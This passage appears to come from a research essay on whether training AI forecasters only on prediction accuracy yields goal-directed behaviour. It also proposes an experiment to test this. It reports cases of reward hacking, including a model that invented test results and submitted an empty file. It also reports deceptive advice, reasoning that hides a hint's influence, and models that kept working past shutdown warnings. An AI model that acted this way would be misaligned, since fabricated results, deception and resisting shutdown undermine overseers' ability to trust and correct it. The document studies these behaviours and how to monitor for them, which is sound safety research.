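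All these side effects concern what happens between the forecast and its score, and none involves an attempt to change the event being forecast. But almost none of these models had any way to change an event, so their records are weak evidence of what they would do if they could.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

A forecaster's chain of thought might reveal whether it has started to weigh the effects of its predictions, but only if the written reasoning reflects the computation that produces the answer.

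Reward hacking is often visible in a model's reasoning. In 72% of the cases Thaman found, the model explicitly justified the shortcut, usually as a sensible way to solve the problem. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and test a small model. It invented the test results and submitted an empty file in place of the model, explaining that it was "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". An auditor who read this would know something was wrong, but in the other 28% of cases would have to rely on the log of commands and files.

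Deceptive advice is harder to spot. Yuan and colleagues cut the final decision from reasoning texts and asked another model to predict it. The model was right for about 97% of the texts that led to honest advice and about 53% of those that led to deceptive advice, many of which read like balanced lists of pros and cons. This is better than random guessing, which would also have flagged half the honest texts, although Yuan and colleagues compare the 53% to chance. An audit with this accuracy would be useful but limited. If 10 texts in 100 led to deception, it would flag about 5 of them, miss the other 5, and wrongly flag about 3 of the 90 honest ones.

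A model's answer may also leave out something that was in its thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied questions that came with a hint, such as a remark that a professor prefers answer B. In some cases the model acknowledged in its thinking that the hint had influenced it, but gave other reasons in its answer. In other cases it mentioned the hint in neither. Leaving the hint out of the answer need not be deliberate, because a tidy answer naturally omits details of how the model reached it. The thinking was of similar length in both groups, with a median of about 4,300 tokens, so long reasoning did not guarantee that the model would mention the hint.

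Training on outcomes could weaken the connection further. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it reasoning that rationalises that outcome. If an event with a 10% chance happens, training reinforces the reasoning that most strongly favoured it, even if that reasoning was bad. This should cancel out over many similar events, because the same reasoning will usually lead to poor scores, but it may not for rare kinds of event. Rewarding good explanations, as Turtel and colleagues did, adds pressure to write convincing text whether or not it describes the real basis of the forecast.

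One of Turtel and colleagues' models also reported a probability that did not fit its own reasoning. It ended a forecast with "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", although the chance that it had missed something was a reason to give less than 1. LawZero's design would prevent this mismatch but would not show why the Explainer chose its statements.

### The evidence by training signal

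| Training signal | Finding | Bearing on prediction-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Task rewards, 13 leading models | Three models kept working past a shutdown warning in 88–95% of runs, but clear instructions nearly always stopped this | Weak, because developers had rewarded finishing tasks |
| Demonstrations (DeepSeek-V3) or reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | Reward hacking in 0.6% and 13.9% of runs | Later training matters, but the comparison does not separate rewards from reasoning |
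| Rewards for checkable answers (OLMo 3) | Instrumental goals rose from 25% to 46% of responses, then fell to 12% | Counts against a steady rise as models learn to reason |
| No new training, reasoning switched on | More honest advice | Counts against reasoning alone causing deception, at least after conversation training |
| Text prediction only (Tice and colleagues) | Harmful choices on 40–45% of questions | Text can supply such choices; the effect of reasoning is unknown |
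| Brier score on recorded events | Better forecasts, with overconfidence and some gibberish | The closest match, but without a test for steering |
| Brier score on next-day events | Better forecasts over eight days | Closest to live-outcome scoring, but the models had little influence to exploit |

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would vary the reward and the reasoning separately. Researchers could train one small base model from scratch, so that they knew all its training data, then train copies of it on the same recorded questions with the same amount of computation. Some copies would answer directly, and others would reason first. In each group, researchers would reward some copies only for accuracy and others for how useful a judge found their forecasts.

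A further group would train in a simulated world where forecasts change the outcomes. These copies should learn to use their influence. If the test failed to detect this behavior in them, a negative result for the other copies would not be evidence that they lack it.

The test would use new questions with recorded answers, such as whether a particular ferry ran on a given day last March. The evidence would stay the same, but the prompt would describe different consequences of the forecast. In one version, the forecast goes into an archive that nobody reads. In another, the operators delete the model if its forecast is above 50%. In a third, they give it more computing power. The forecast can't change whether the ferry ran, so an honest forecaster would give the same probability each time. A control version would add an irrelevant detail of similar length, because any change in wording can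 shift a language model's answer slightly.

The competing views predict different results. The table shows which copies should shift their forecasts if goals come from only one source.

| Training | Goals come from task rewards | Goals come from reasoning | Goals come from imitated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, answers directly | No shift | No shift | Shift |
| Accuracy, thinks first | No shift | **Shift** | Shift |
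| Judge's rating, answers directly | Shift | No shift | Shift |
| Judge's rating, thinks first | Shift | Shift | Shift |

The second row matters most for the safety case. If a shift appeared there but not in the first row, that would mean reasoning had produced a goal-directed disposition even though only the prediction was scored. If the sources combine, the size of the shift in each row would show how much each source contributes. Researchers could isolate the effect of imitated text by training a second base model on documents that don't discuss AI.

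The number of questions needed is manageable. Suppose changes in wording typically move a forecast's log-odds by 0.5 in either direction, and researchers want to detect an average shift of 0.05, or a little over one percentage point for a forecast near 50%. The usual formula gives (2.8 × 0.5/0.05)² = 784 pairs of questions for an 80% chance of detecting that shift.

The number of training runs is a bigger problem. If a disposition forms in one run in ten, 10 runs would miss it 35% of the time and 30 runs about 4% of the time. If it forms in one run in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, which is practical only with very small models. Small models might also fail to understand what deletion or extra computing power would mean for them. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment with larger models, using fewer runs, and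 check whether any shift grows with the model's ability to forecast.
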